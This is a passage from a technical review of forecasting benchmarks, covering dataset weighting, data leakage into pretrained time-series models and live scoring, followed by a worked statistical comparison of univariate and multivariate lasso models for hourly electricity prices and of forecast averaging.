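The ranking hardly changes when each domain or each frequency gets equal weight, and the top three keep their order. Toto-1.0 passes TabPFN-TS by 0.2 points when domains have equal weight. The statistical ensemble, which combines several classical methods, passes CatBoost under both weightings. With equal weight per frequency, it also passes TFT, a neural network, on win rate (52.7 against 45.5 percent). Classical methods may be relatively strong on short, low-frequency series. If so, a company that forecasts quarterly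 figures should look at those tasks separately.

Weighting groups equally can give a few tasks in a small group a large influence. If the tasks are independent and equally variable, the average of the 100 tasks weighted by domain is only as precise as an average of about 74 equally weighted tasks. An analyst could also choose the grouping after seeing the results. Reweighting can't show how the models would perform on kinds of data that the benchmark doesn't contain.

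### Near-duplicates and a fixed list

Near-duplicates can be hard to recognise. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, found that one electricity dataset appears as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in a third. Another dataset is a subset of Australian electricity demand with the values divided by 1,000. Conversely, two collections contain ride data under the same name, but one has Uber rides and the other Lyft rides. An analyst therefore has to compare the values themselves, allowing for changes of scale and frequency.

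Once the duplicates are known, the analyst can average the results within each source and count each source once. Whether to merge results is less clear when the same data are used for different forecasting tasks. *fev-bench* includes data from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, at hourly, daily, weekly and monthly intervals. Forecasting the next 168 hours is a different task from forecasting the next 12 months, but a model that suits ERCOT's data may have an advantage in both. Reporting the overall result with and without merging shows whether the choice matters.

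None of these checks helps if the researchers have left out the datasets on which their model did badly. Nießl and colleagues recommend setting the criteria for including datasets before running the study. A rule such as "every public hourly price series with at least six years of data" is better than a list of dataset names, because readers can check whether a series is missing.

Dau and colleagues ask anyone who tests on only part of their archive to explain why. They accept practical reasons, such as a method being too slow for large datasets or meant only for heart recordings. From about 2006 to 2011, users of the archive had to promise informally to test on all of it, but some still reported results for only a subset. A dated public plan is stronger than such a promise because readers can compare it with the published results.

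### Models that may have seen the test data

A list of datasets can unintentionally favour a pretrained forecasting model, because the model may have seen some of them in training. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 such models and identified 401 datasets. Only 6 percent of these, about 24, had never been used to train any of the models. The Australian electricity demand data, for example, were used to train Lag-Llama and Timer, but served as unseen test data for Chronos and TimesFM.

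The benchmark paper *GIFT-Eval* (2024) shows that this overlap can matter. The researchers trained new versions of the Moirai models on data kept separate from the benchmark and compared them with the originals, which had seen some of the test datasets. The originals were usually more accurate on the affected datasets, especially at long horizons. The overlap may not explain the whole difference, because the rest of the training data also differed between the two versions.

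A model can also benefit from training on related series that cover the test period, even if it was never trained on the test series itself. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid, in which a model was trained on bus, train and road data but not on metro data. Its MAE on metro ridership was 439 when the training data ended before the test period, and 248 when the training data continued through it.

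Nearly all the Madrid training series were closely related to the metro, so Meyer and colleagues also tested a training set with few related series. They trained a small model on 484 series, only seven of them stock indices, and tested it on the American S&P 500 index in 2020. Up to 1 May, a period that included the pandemic crash, the average MAE was about 190 when the other indices covered 2020 and 217 when they stopped in 2019. After that, the two versions were almost equally accurate, as expected if the advantage came from training on the crash in other markets. The size of the effect in large pretrained models is still unknown.

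Low error does not reliably show that a model has memorised a series. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites an audit of tests for memorisation, which found that low error often means only that the series is smooth or that the model generalises well. Benchmarks with public data therefore have to rely on developers to declare which data they trained on.

### Dropping tasks or substituting scores

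A benchmark could drop the tasks that a model was trained on. If it drops them only for that model, the models are no longer tested on the same tasks, and a model that was trained on the hard ones gets an easier test. Dropping them for every model keeps the comparison fair, but the benchmark then shrinks whenever developers report that a new model was trained on some of the remaining tasks.

*fev-bench* avoids both problems by substituting Chronos-Bolt's scores for a model's own on tasks the model has seen in training. Shchur and colleagues chose Chronos-Bolt because, when they released the benchmark, it was the strongest univariate model (one that uses only a series' own past values) with no overlap. Every model then has a score on all 100 tasks, and developers of strong models have a reason not to train on the test data. Suppose a model would have a skill score of 35 percent on any group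 of tasks but has seen 28 percent of the benchmark's tasks. If Chronos-Bolt has its usual point-forecast score of 26.5 percent on those tasks, the substitution lowers the model's overall score to about 32.7 percent. The substitution raises the score of a model weaker than Chronos-Bolt, so it works best for models near the top.

To check the effect of the rule, they left out Moirai-2.0, which had been trained on too many of the tasks, and then dropped the ten tasks that at least one remaining model had been trained on. The order of the remaining models stayed the same, but TiRex's lead over TimesFM-2.5 on probabilistic forecasts shrank from 0.4 points to 0.1. All ten tasks had a declared overlap with TimesFM-2.5's training data, so the substituted scores had probably made its result slightly worse.

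Both remedies depend on honest declarations of training data and on what counts as overlap. Shchur and colleagues don't count training on the same data at another frequency as overlap. Meyer and colleagues argue that it should count, because hourly demand data, for example, already contain the trends and seasonal patterns in the weekly totals. The stricter rule is safer for judging performance on new data, but it would disqualify more results.

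### Scoring forecasts of the future

The most reliable way to prevent leakage is to collect the forecasts before the outcomes exist. Nobody then needs to declare training data, and outcomes that haven't happened yet can't leak through related series. *TS-Arena* (2025) collects forecasts this way for 186 energy series and had held more than 5,000 forecasting rounds when the paper appeared. *EnergyBench* also scores only forecasts made in advance.

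A weaker version of this test uses past data from after the models' release. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) does this for the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic zones. The models can't have trained on those hours, but the researchers made the forecasts after the outcomes were known, so they could have adjusted the comparison to suit them. To limit this, they registered their plan in advance, and they also keep a separate log of live forecasts. A model released next year may have trained on the same hours, so adding it to the comparison would mean testing all the models on a new period.

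Live scoring starts with a short record, and *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) points out that models that join at different times may be scored over different periods. The first results from *EnergyBench* cover only about a month of autumn, and Genov and colleagues warn that other models may lead in summer or winter. They also chose their comparisons after seeing the record, so comparisons still need to be planned in advance even when the forecasts are live.

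Many live tests also take too long to give developers feedback. *fev-bench* includes yearly carbon dioxide emissions, with forecasts up to five years ahead, so a live version would take five years to score one full forecast. Live benchmarks therefore tend to use public series that are updated often, such as electricity data. A model that wins on these series may not be the best for annual or quarterly figures.

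## A worked case of univariate and multivariate electricity price models

Ziel and Weron tried to settle an old disagreement about how to arrange hourly electricity prices for forecasting. Univariate models treat the prices as one long series of consecutive hours, while multivariate models treat them as a table with a row for each day and a column for each of the 24 hours.

The argument for multivariate models is that one auction sets all 24 prices at once, and that hours differ in demand, costs and bidding. In Italy, for example, solar output drops in the evening, and researchers found that gas and hydro plants can then push prices up. The argument for univariate models is that a model with one set of coefficients for all hours can be fitted to 24 times as many observations. Earlier studies had compared only a few simple models and disagreed. A 2004 study found separate hourly models uniformly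 better in the German market. A 2016 study by Ziel found univariate models generally better in the first half of the day and multivariate models generally better in the second half.

### The two kinds of model

The 58 models in the 2018 study consist of 36 multivariate models, 20 univariate models and two simple benchmarks. They use only past prices and the calendar, with no forecasts of weather or demand. Each forecast uses the previous 730 days. Of the 12 price series, 11 are European and run from July 2010 to July 2016. The twelfth comes from a forecasting competition and probably covers an American market.

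Price spikes would dominate a least-squares fit, so Ziel and Weron shrink them first. They subtract the median price, divide by a measure of the typical deviation from it, and apply the function $\mathrm{asinh}(x)=\ln(x+\sqrt{x^2+1})$, which also works for negative prices. A price 10 typical deviations above the median becomes 3.0, and one 100 deviations above it becomes 5.3. They then convert the forecasts back to euros. They do this for every model except one benchmark.

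Let $Y_t$ be the transformed price at hour $t$. The best univariate model is

$$Y_t = a_{w}+\sum_{k=1}^{196}\phi_k Y_{t-k}+b_{w}Y_{t-1}+c_{w}Y_{t-24}+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $w$ is the hour of the week, from 1 to 168. The price depends on the previous 196 hours, with extra effects of the last hour and of the same hour yesterday that can differ for each hour of the week. The model has 700 coefficients.

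The model forecasts one hour at a time, starting with the first hour of tomorrow, and treats each forecast as an actual price when forecasting later hours. Errors can therefore carry over. If the first forecast is 4 units too high and the combined coefficient on the previous hour's price is 0.9, the second forecast starts out 3.6 units too high.

The best multivariate model has a separate equation for each hour $h$ of day $d$:

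$$Y_{d,h}=a_{h,v}+\sum_{k=1}^{8}\sum_{l=1}^{24}\phi_{h,k,l}Y_{d-k,l}+\sum_{k=1}^{8}\left(\alpha_{h,k}Y^{\min}_{d-k}+\beta_{h,k}Y^{\max}_{d-k}\right)+b_{h,v}Y_{d-1,h}+c_{h,v}Y_{d-1,24}+\varepsilon_{d,h}.$$

Here $v$ is the day of the week, and $Y^{\min}$ and $Y^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest prices of a day. Each equation can use all 24 prices from each of the last eight days, which links the hours. It forecasts its hour directly from known prices, without using other forecasts.

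Each of the multivariate model's 24 equations has 229 coefficients, or about 5,500 for the whole day, and is estimated from 730 daily observations. This gives about three observations per coefficient, compared with 25 for the univariate model. The two models use almost the same past prices. Ziel and Weron show that a univariate autoregression can be rewritten as 24 linked equations with strict restrictions on the coefficients. These restrictions reduce estimation noise if they are roughly true, but bias the forecasts if prices behave differently from hour to hour.

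Both models rely on the lasso, a method that keeps long regressions from fitting noise. It chooses coefficients $\beta$ to minimise

$$\sum(\text{error})^2+\lambda\sum_k|\beta_k|,$$

which pulls them towards zero and sets many of them exactly to zero. The penalty $\lambda$ comes from an information criterion, a formula that weighs the fit against the number of coefficients kept. Ziel and Weron tried three criteria. With 730 observations, the Akaike criterion charges 2 units per coefficient, the Hannan-Quinn criterion 3.8 and the Bayesian criterion 6.6. Hannan-Quinn gave the best forecasts on average for both kinds of model. Without any penalty, accuracy deteriorated for both, but it collapsed only for the multivariate models, as one would expect with three observations per coefficient.

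### Results for the ten main models

The paper gives detailed results for ten models, chosen as the best of their class. Their m.p.d.f.b., the average percentage by which a model's error exceeds the lowest error on each dataset, was:

| Model | Type | On MAE (%) | On RMSE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, 24 linked equations | Multivariate | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| The same without weekday-specific price effects | Multivariate | 0.62 | 0.62 |
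| Lasso, one hourly series | Univariate | 1.04 | 1.84 |
| The same without hour-specific price effects | Univariate | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Autoregression, one hourly series | Univariate | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Short regressions with hand-picked variables | Multivariate | 3.36 | 2.61 |
| Vector autoregression | Multivariate | 5.59 | 4.53 |
| 24 unlinked autoregressions | Multivariate | 11.84 | 9.57 |
| Price one day or one week earlier | Benchmark | 47.60 | 47.93 |
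| Average price for that hour of the week | Benchmark | 104.96 | 77.24 |

The two best models are multivariate, but so are the three worst, excluding the benchmarks. The average m.p.d.f.b. on MAE is 4.4 percent for the five multivariate models in the table and 1.4 percent for the three univariate ones. Which approach looks more accurate therefore depends on whether we compare group averages or the best model in each group.

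Links between the hours affect accuracy far more than whether a model is labelled univariate or multivariate. The 24 unlinked autoregressions predict each hour's price only from prices at the same hour on earlier days. A vector autoregression, which predicts all 24 prices jointly from all the prices of recent days, has half their deviation from the best model. Ziel and Weron attribute this to the last price of the previous day, which only the vector autoregression can use for every hour. The multivariate lasso kept that price in its equations for the first few hours of the day every time they re-estimated it.

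The univariate lasso also relies mostly on a few informative prices. It kept the prices from 23 to 26 hours earlier at least 98 percent of the time, and the price from 12 hours earlier less than 5 percent of the time. Because the two models use such similar information, they are unlikely to differ much in accuracy.

### The two best models on each dataset

The next table compares the best multivariate lasso with the best univariate lasso. The MAEs and test results are from the paper. The lead is $100\ln(\mathrm{MAE}_U/\mathrm{MAE}_M)$, which is close to the percentage difference when the gap is small and is positive when the multivariate model is better. The paper does not report the lead or the calculations based on it, but they follow from its published MAEs.

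| Dataset | Multivariate MAE | Univariate MAE | Multivariate lead | Whole-day test favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 5.948 | 5.958 | 0.17 | Neither |
| Switzerland | 3.926 | 4.013 | 2.19 | Multivariate |
| Germany and Austria (EPEX auction) | 5.118 | 5.048 | −1.38 | Univariate |
| France | 4.818 | 4.880 | 1.28 | Neither |
| Germany and Austria (EXAA auction) | 4.152 | 4.120 | −0.77 | Neither |
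| Competition data | 6.724 | 6.802 | 1.15 | Neither |
| Western Denmark | 5.128 | 5.079 | −0.96 | Univariate |
| Eastern Denmark | 4.804 | 4.751 | −1.11 | Univariate |
| Nordic system price | 1.692 | 1.752 | 3.48 | Multivariate |
| Spain | 6.016 | 6.123 | 1.76 | Multivariate |
| Portugal | 6.237 | 6.320 | 1.32 | Multivariate |
| Czech Republic | 4.524 | 4.452 | −1.60 | Univariate |

The multivariate model has the lower MAE on seven datasets and the univariate model on five. If each model were equally likely to have the lower MAE on each dataset, a split at least this uneven would occur 77 percent of the time.

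The seven positive leads add up to 11.35 and the five negative ones to −5.82. The average lead is therefore

$$\frac{11.35-5.82}{12}=0.46,$$

so the geometric mean of the multivariate model's MAEs is 0.46 percent lower. The gap in m.p.d.f.b. is also 0.46 points (1.04 minus 0.58), because the two measures nearly coincide for models this close to the best. The 12 leads have a standard deviation of 1.64, which gives a standard error of

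$$\frac{1.64}{\sqrt{12}}=0.47.$$

The average lead is about as large as its standard error, and its 95 percent interval runs from −0.58 to 1.50 percent. If the 12 markets were a random sample, we could not tell from them which model is better in markets generally. The 95 percent prediction interval for one more market of the same kind is much wider, from −3.3 to 4.2 percent.

This standard error covers only the uncertainty about which markets the study includes. A trader who deals only in these 12 markets would need a standard error calculated from the daily errors.

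A single dataset supplies most of the lead. The Nordic system price contributes 3.48 of the total of 5.53, or 63 percent. Without it, the average lead falls to

$$\frac{5.53-3.48}{11}=0.19$$

percent. Removing Switzerland as well puts the univariate model ahead by 0.01 percent, so the overall winner depends on two of the 12 datasets. In a plain average of the MAEs, the multivariate model leads by 0.36 percent, and the Nordic system price supplies only 28 percent of that. Its errors are small in euros, so it counts for less than in an average of percentages.

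The 12 markets are not independent either. The univariate model's five wins are all in Germany and three of its neighbours, Austria, Denmark and the Czech Republic. Two of the multivariate model's seven wins are in Spain and Portugal, whose prices are closely linked. One way to allow for this is to merge the two German-Austrian auctions, the two Danish zones, and Spain with Portugal, so that each pair counts once. The lead then rises to 0.68 percent and its standard error to 0.56. Adding the Nordic system price to the Danish group gives a lead of 0.52 percent. The lead is not clearly different from zero with either grouping.

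Choosing the best version of each model after seeing the results also makes both look more accurate than they are. The study includes 16 lasso models of each kind, so neither kind had more chances to score well by luck. The multivariate lead doesn't depend on a single lucky version, since every multivariate lasso with the Hannan-Quinn criterion had a lower average deviation than any univariate lasso. But these versions are close variants of one another, so their similar results add little evidence.

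On RMSE the gap in m.p.d.f.b. is 1.05 points, more than twice the gap on MAE. The univariate model may therefore make very large errors somewhat more often, perhaps because a bad forecast early in the day carries over to later hours. The paper gives RMSE only as an average over the datasets, so readers can't check whether one or two markets also produce this gap.

### Where each model is better

An average lead near zero could mean that the models are equally good everywhere, or that each is better in some markets. The whole-day tests, which compare the two models' total errors for each day, support the second explanation. The multivariate model was significantly better in four markets, the univariate model in four others, and neither in the remaining four.

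The charts of these tests show any p-value above 10 percent as no difference. If the multivariate model were at least as good in every market, the univariate model would have at most a 2.6 percent chance of winning four or more of 12 independent tests at the 10 percent level. The same limit applies with the roles reversed. Counting the Danish zones as one market and Spain and Portugal as another leaves each model with three wins in ten markets and raises the limit to 7 percent. The evidence that the better model changes between markets is therefore fairly good but not conclusive. This calculation may understate the evidence because it does not account for how far below 10 percent the p-values were.

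Whether a lead is statistically significant doesn't depend only on its size. A gap of 0.96 percent was significant in western Denmark, while one of 1.28 percent in France was not. French prices had extreme spikes, which probably made the daily differences between the models' errors more variable. The competition data have only 352 test days, so a lead of 1.15 percent there is also hard to distinguish from chance.

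Splitting the results by season gives a clearer exception to the overall ranking. The table shows the m.p.d.f.b. on MAE, in percent:

| Model | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multivariate lasso (best version) | 1.42 | 1.26 | 1.38 | 1.21 |
| Univariate lasso (best version) | 1.90 | 2.11 | 0.80 | 1.86 |
| Univariate autoregression | 3.93 | 2.80 | 0.78 | 2.69 |

The univariate models lead in autumn, and the simple autoregression has the lowest average. The univariate lasso is the best model in Switzerland that season, although the multivariate lasso beats it there by more than 2 percent over the whole year.

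Ziel and Weron suggest that prices and their volatility tend to rise towards the end of the year in most of these markets, and that univariate models adapt faster because they use every hourly price of the past week. They also point out that the team that won the 2014 price forecasting competition used a special model for its December tasks. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the European data contain only four autumns. A better test would be to check whether univariate models also do well in another period of rising prices, such as 2021.

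The seasonal deviations are mostly higher than the annual ones. The multivariate lasso's deviation averages 1.32 percent over the four seasons but is 0.58 percent for the full period. Part of the increase is probably real, because different models suit different seasons, and part of it is luck in the lowest errors, which has more effect in a shorter test period.

The hourly tests gave the most mixed results. No lasso model was significantly better than its competitors at all 24 hours, and most of the significant whole-day results came from a few hours. In Belgium, the univariate model was significantly better at seven hours and significantly worse at five. On average, chance alone would produce about one significant hour for each model. The multivariate model still had the lower MAE in Belgium, by 0.01 euros.

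In six of the 12 markets, the multivariate model was more often better in the morning, while in seven the univariate model was more often better in the late evening and at night. This is roughly the opposite of Ziel's earlier result for simpler models. Ziel and Weron suggest that the larger number of coefficients or the new information criterion may explain the change. A forecaster would therefore need to check a rule such as "use the multivariate model in the morning" on new data and with the exact models they plan to use.

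### Why averaging the forecasts beats both

Ziel and Weron also averaged the two models' forecasts, with equal weights fixed in advance. On each of the 12 datasets, the averaged forecast had a lower MAE than the better of the two models, by between 0.33 and 1.75 percent. The improvement was significant in eight markets. The comparison was demanding because nobody could have known beforehand which model would be better in each market.

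Averaging helps whenever the actual price falls between the two forecasts. Suppose one model forecasts 48 euros, the other forecasts 54, and the price is 50. Their absolute errors are 2 and 4, which average 3, but the averaged forecast of 51 misses by only 1. The saving of 2 equals the smaller of the two errors. If the price had been 60, the errors would have been 12 and 6, and the averaged forecast would have missed by 9, with no saving. For any two models, therefore,

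$$\mathrm{MAE}_{\text{average}}=\frac{\mathrm{MAE}_1+\mathrm{MAE}_2}{2}-S,$$

where $S$ is the average saving over all hours. It is never negative, so averaging can't do worse than the midpoint between the two models. To beat the better model, $S$ must exceed half the gap between them.

The published MAEs are enough to calculate $S$ for every market. The table gives four of them, with the last two columns in percent:

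| Dataset | Better model | Other model | Averaged forecast | Saving $S$ relative to the midpoint | Improvement on the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 5.948 | 5.958 | 5.844 | 1.8 | 1.75 |
| Germany and Austria (EPEX) | 5.048 | 5.118 | 5.007 | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| Western Denmark | 5.079 | 5.128 | 5.045 | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| Nordic system price | 1.692 | 1.752 | 1.687 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The saving is between 1.1 and 2.0 percent in all 12 markets. The improvement on the better model varies more because it also depends on how close the two models are. Belgium has the largest improvement because the two models are almost equally accurate there. The Nordic system price has the largest saving but the smallest improvement, because the univariate model is 3.5 percent worse than the multivariate one, which offsets most of the saving.

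A similar formula explains the effect for squared errors. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two forecasts,

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{average}}=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}_1+\mathrm{MSE}_2}{2}-\frac{1}{4}\,\overline{(f_1-f_2)^2},$$

where the bar denotes an average over all hours. The benefit grows with the disagreement between the forecasts. Two accurate models with different structures make good partners, and two near-copies do not.

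Averaging lowers the geometric mean of the MAEs by 1.4 percent compared with using the multivariate model everywhere, with a standard error across datasets of 0.2. This gain is about three times the multivariate model's lead over the univariate one, and far more certain. It is also larger than the 0.5 percent gain from knowing in advance which of the two models would be more accurate in each market and using only that one.

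The averaged forecast has a lower MAE than the multivariate model in every dataset, but the improvement was not significant in Spain, Portugal, the Nordic system and the competition data, where the multivariate model was the better of the two being averaged. Ziel and Weron also picked the pair after seeing how all 58 models performed, so an analyst who had to choose in advance might have gained a little less.

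### Later studies of electricity prices

Gianfreda, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020) reached a firmer conclusion in *Comparing the forecasting performances of linear models for electricity prices*, finding that multivariate models outperformed univariate ones in Germany, Denmark, Italy and Spain. But they use "univariate" for a set of 24 unlinked models, one for each hour of the day, which Ziel and Weron count as a simple multivariate design. Neither their univariate nor their multivariate models treat the prices as one long hourly series.

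They tested the models with and without forecasts of demand, wind and solar power and the prices of fuels and carbon permits. The table gives the RMSE, averaged over the 24 hours, in euros per megawatt-hour:

| Country | Past prices only: unlinked | Past prices only: linked | With demand, renewables and fuels: unlinked | With demand, renewables and fuels: linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8.259 | 6.839 | 6.326 | 5.964 |
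| Denmark | 8.468 | 7.197 | 6.969 | 6.974 |
| Italy | 6.838 | 6.507 | 6.469 | 6.357 |
| Spain | 6.299 | 5.110 | 5.197 | 4.262 |

When the models use only past prices, linking the hours reduces the error by 5 to 19 percent. This agrees with the large gap between the unlinked autoregressions and the vector autoregression in the 2018 study. The extra data shrink the reduction to 6 percent in Germany and 2 percent in Italy, and eliminate it in Denmark. It remains about as large only in Spain, at 18 percent. A likely reason is that yesterday's prices at other hours partly stand in for information about demand and weather, so they are less useful once the model has that information directly.

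Linking the hours helps most just after midnight. In Germany, it reduces the RMSE for the first hour of the day by 41 percent, from 7.240 to 4.278, but the RMSE for hour 22 by only 2 percent. An unlinked model for the first hour uses prices from at least 24 hours earlier, while a linked model also uses the price from the previous hour. A univariate model uses that price too, which helps explain how it can compete with 24 linked equations.

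Linked hourly equations are now common. *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* uses 24 of them with a 728-day window, almost the same length as in the 2018 study. Koechlin, Bovera and Secchi (2025), in *Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting Using Merit-Order Curves Time Series*, cite the 2018 study to justify treating the hours separately. Their models, tested on Italian, German and French prices from 2024, forecast the auction's supply and demand curves and find the price where the curves cross, rather than forecasting the price directly.

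The results of Koechlin and colleagues are as uneven as those of 2018. Forecasting the curves was competitive with the best direct methods in Italy and France and reduced the MAE by up to 27 percent around midday, when abundant solar power often lowers prices. In Germany, direct price forecasts were clearly and significantly more accurate. The researchers note that all but one of the earlier studies of such curves used a single market, where this difference could not have been seen.

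*Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026), which compares linear models, neural networks and combinations of them, also found that the models' relative performance changes from hour to hour. A linked lasso model had the lowest RMSE in the first hour of the day. In the German market, even a plain linear model was more accurate than the benchmark neural network.

Other recent work separates the forecast for each hour from the dependence between hours. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (2026) fits a model for each hour and then estimates how the hours move together. One version estimates this separately for each weekday. *From electricity prices to profits* (2026) starts from univariate models with one specification for the whole day and keeps the pattern of past errors within each day so that its simulated prices move together realistically.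 *Online Multivariate Regularized Distributional Regression for High-dimensional Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) models the joint distribution of the 24 prices directly and includes versions that assume independence, to measure the effect of modelling the dependence.

MAE and RMSE don't measure how well a model captures the relationship between prices in different hours, because they score each hour's forecast separately. Two models with identical point forecasts get identical scores even if only one of them correctly predicts that a high price at 18:00 usually comes with a high price at 19:00. That relationship may matter a great deal to a battery owner, whose profit depends on the price difference between two hours. The small gap between the two lasso models therefore reflects only the accuracy of their point forecasts, not how well either framework describes the whole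 day.

### Pretrained models and several series at once

Pretrained forecasting models have made the univariate approach popular again, since most of them forecast one series at a time. *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) compares several of these models with statistical and machine-learning models retrained daily. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) makes a similar comparison for Germany, Poland and Spain, using prices up to the end of 2025. Such comparisons can help a user choose a model, but they can't isolate the effect of treating the prices as one series because the models also differ in training data and design.

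A cleaner experiment runs the same model in both ways. Shchur and colleagues did this on the 35 tasks in *fev-bench* that ask for forecasts of several related series. Chronos-2 and Toto-1.0 can forecast the series jointly, so that each forecast draws on all of them, or one at a time. The skill scores, based on quantile forecasts rather than MAE, were:

| Model | Jointly | One at a time | Reduction in error |
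|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 55.0% | 54.4% | 1.3% |
| Toto-1.0 | 54.7% | 54.1% | 1.3% |

The last column is calculated from the scores. For Chronos-2, the error relative to the baseline falls from 0.456 to 0.450. Shchur and colleagues call these gains modest and cite an earlier study in which univariate models often matched multivariate ones. The question differs slightly from the 2018 one because the series here are separate quantities rather than the 24 hours of one price. The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it looks because both ran on the same 35 tasks.

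Adding covariates made a much larger difference. On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, such as weather or promotions, using them raised the skill score of Chronos-2 from 40.9 to 47.0 percent, which reduced the error by about 10 percent. In the study by Gianfreda and colleagues, adding demand, renewables and fuels to the linked models reduced the RMSE by 13 percent in Germany and 17 percent in Spain, but by only 2 to 3 percent in Italy and Denmark. A forecaster who uses only past prices will probably gain more from adding such data than from switching between a good univariate and a good multivariate model.
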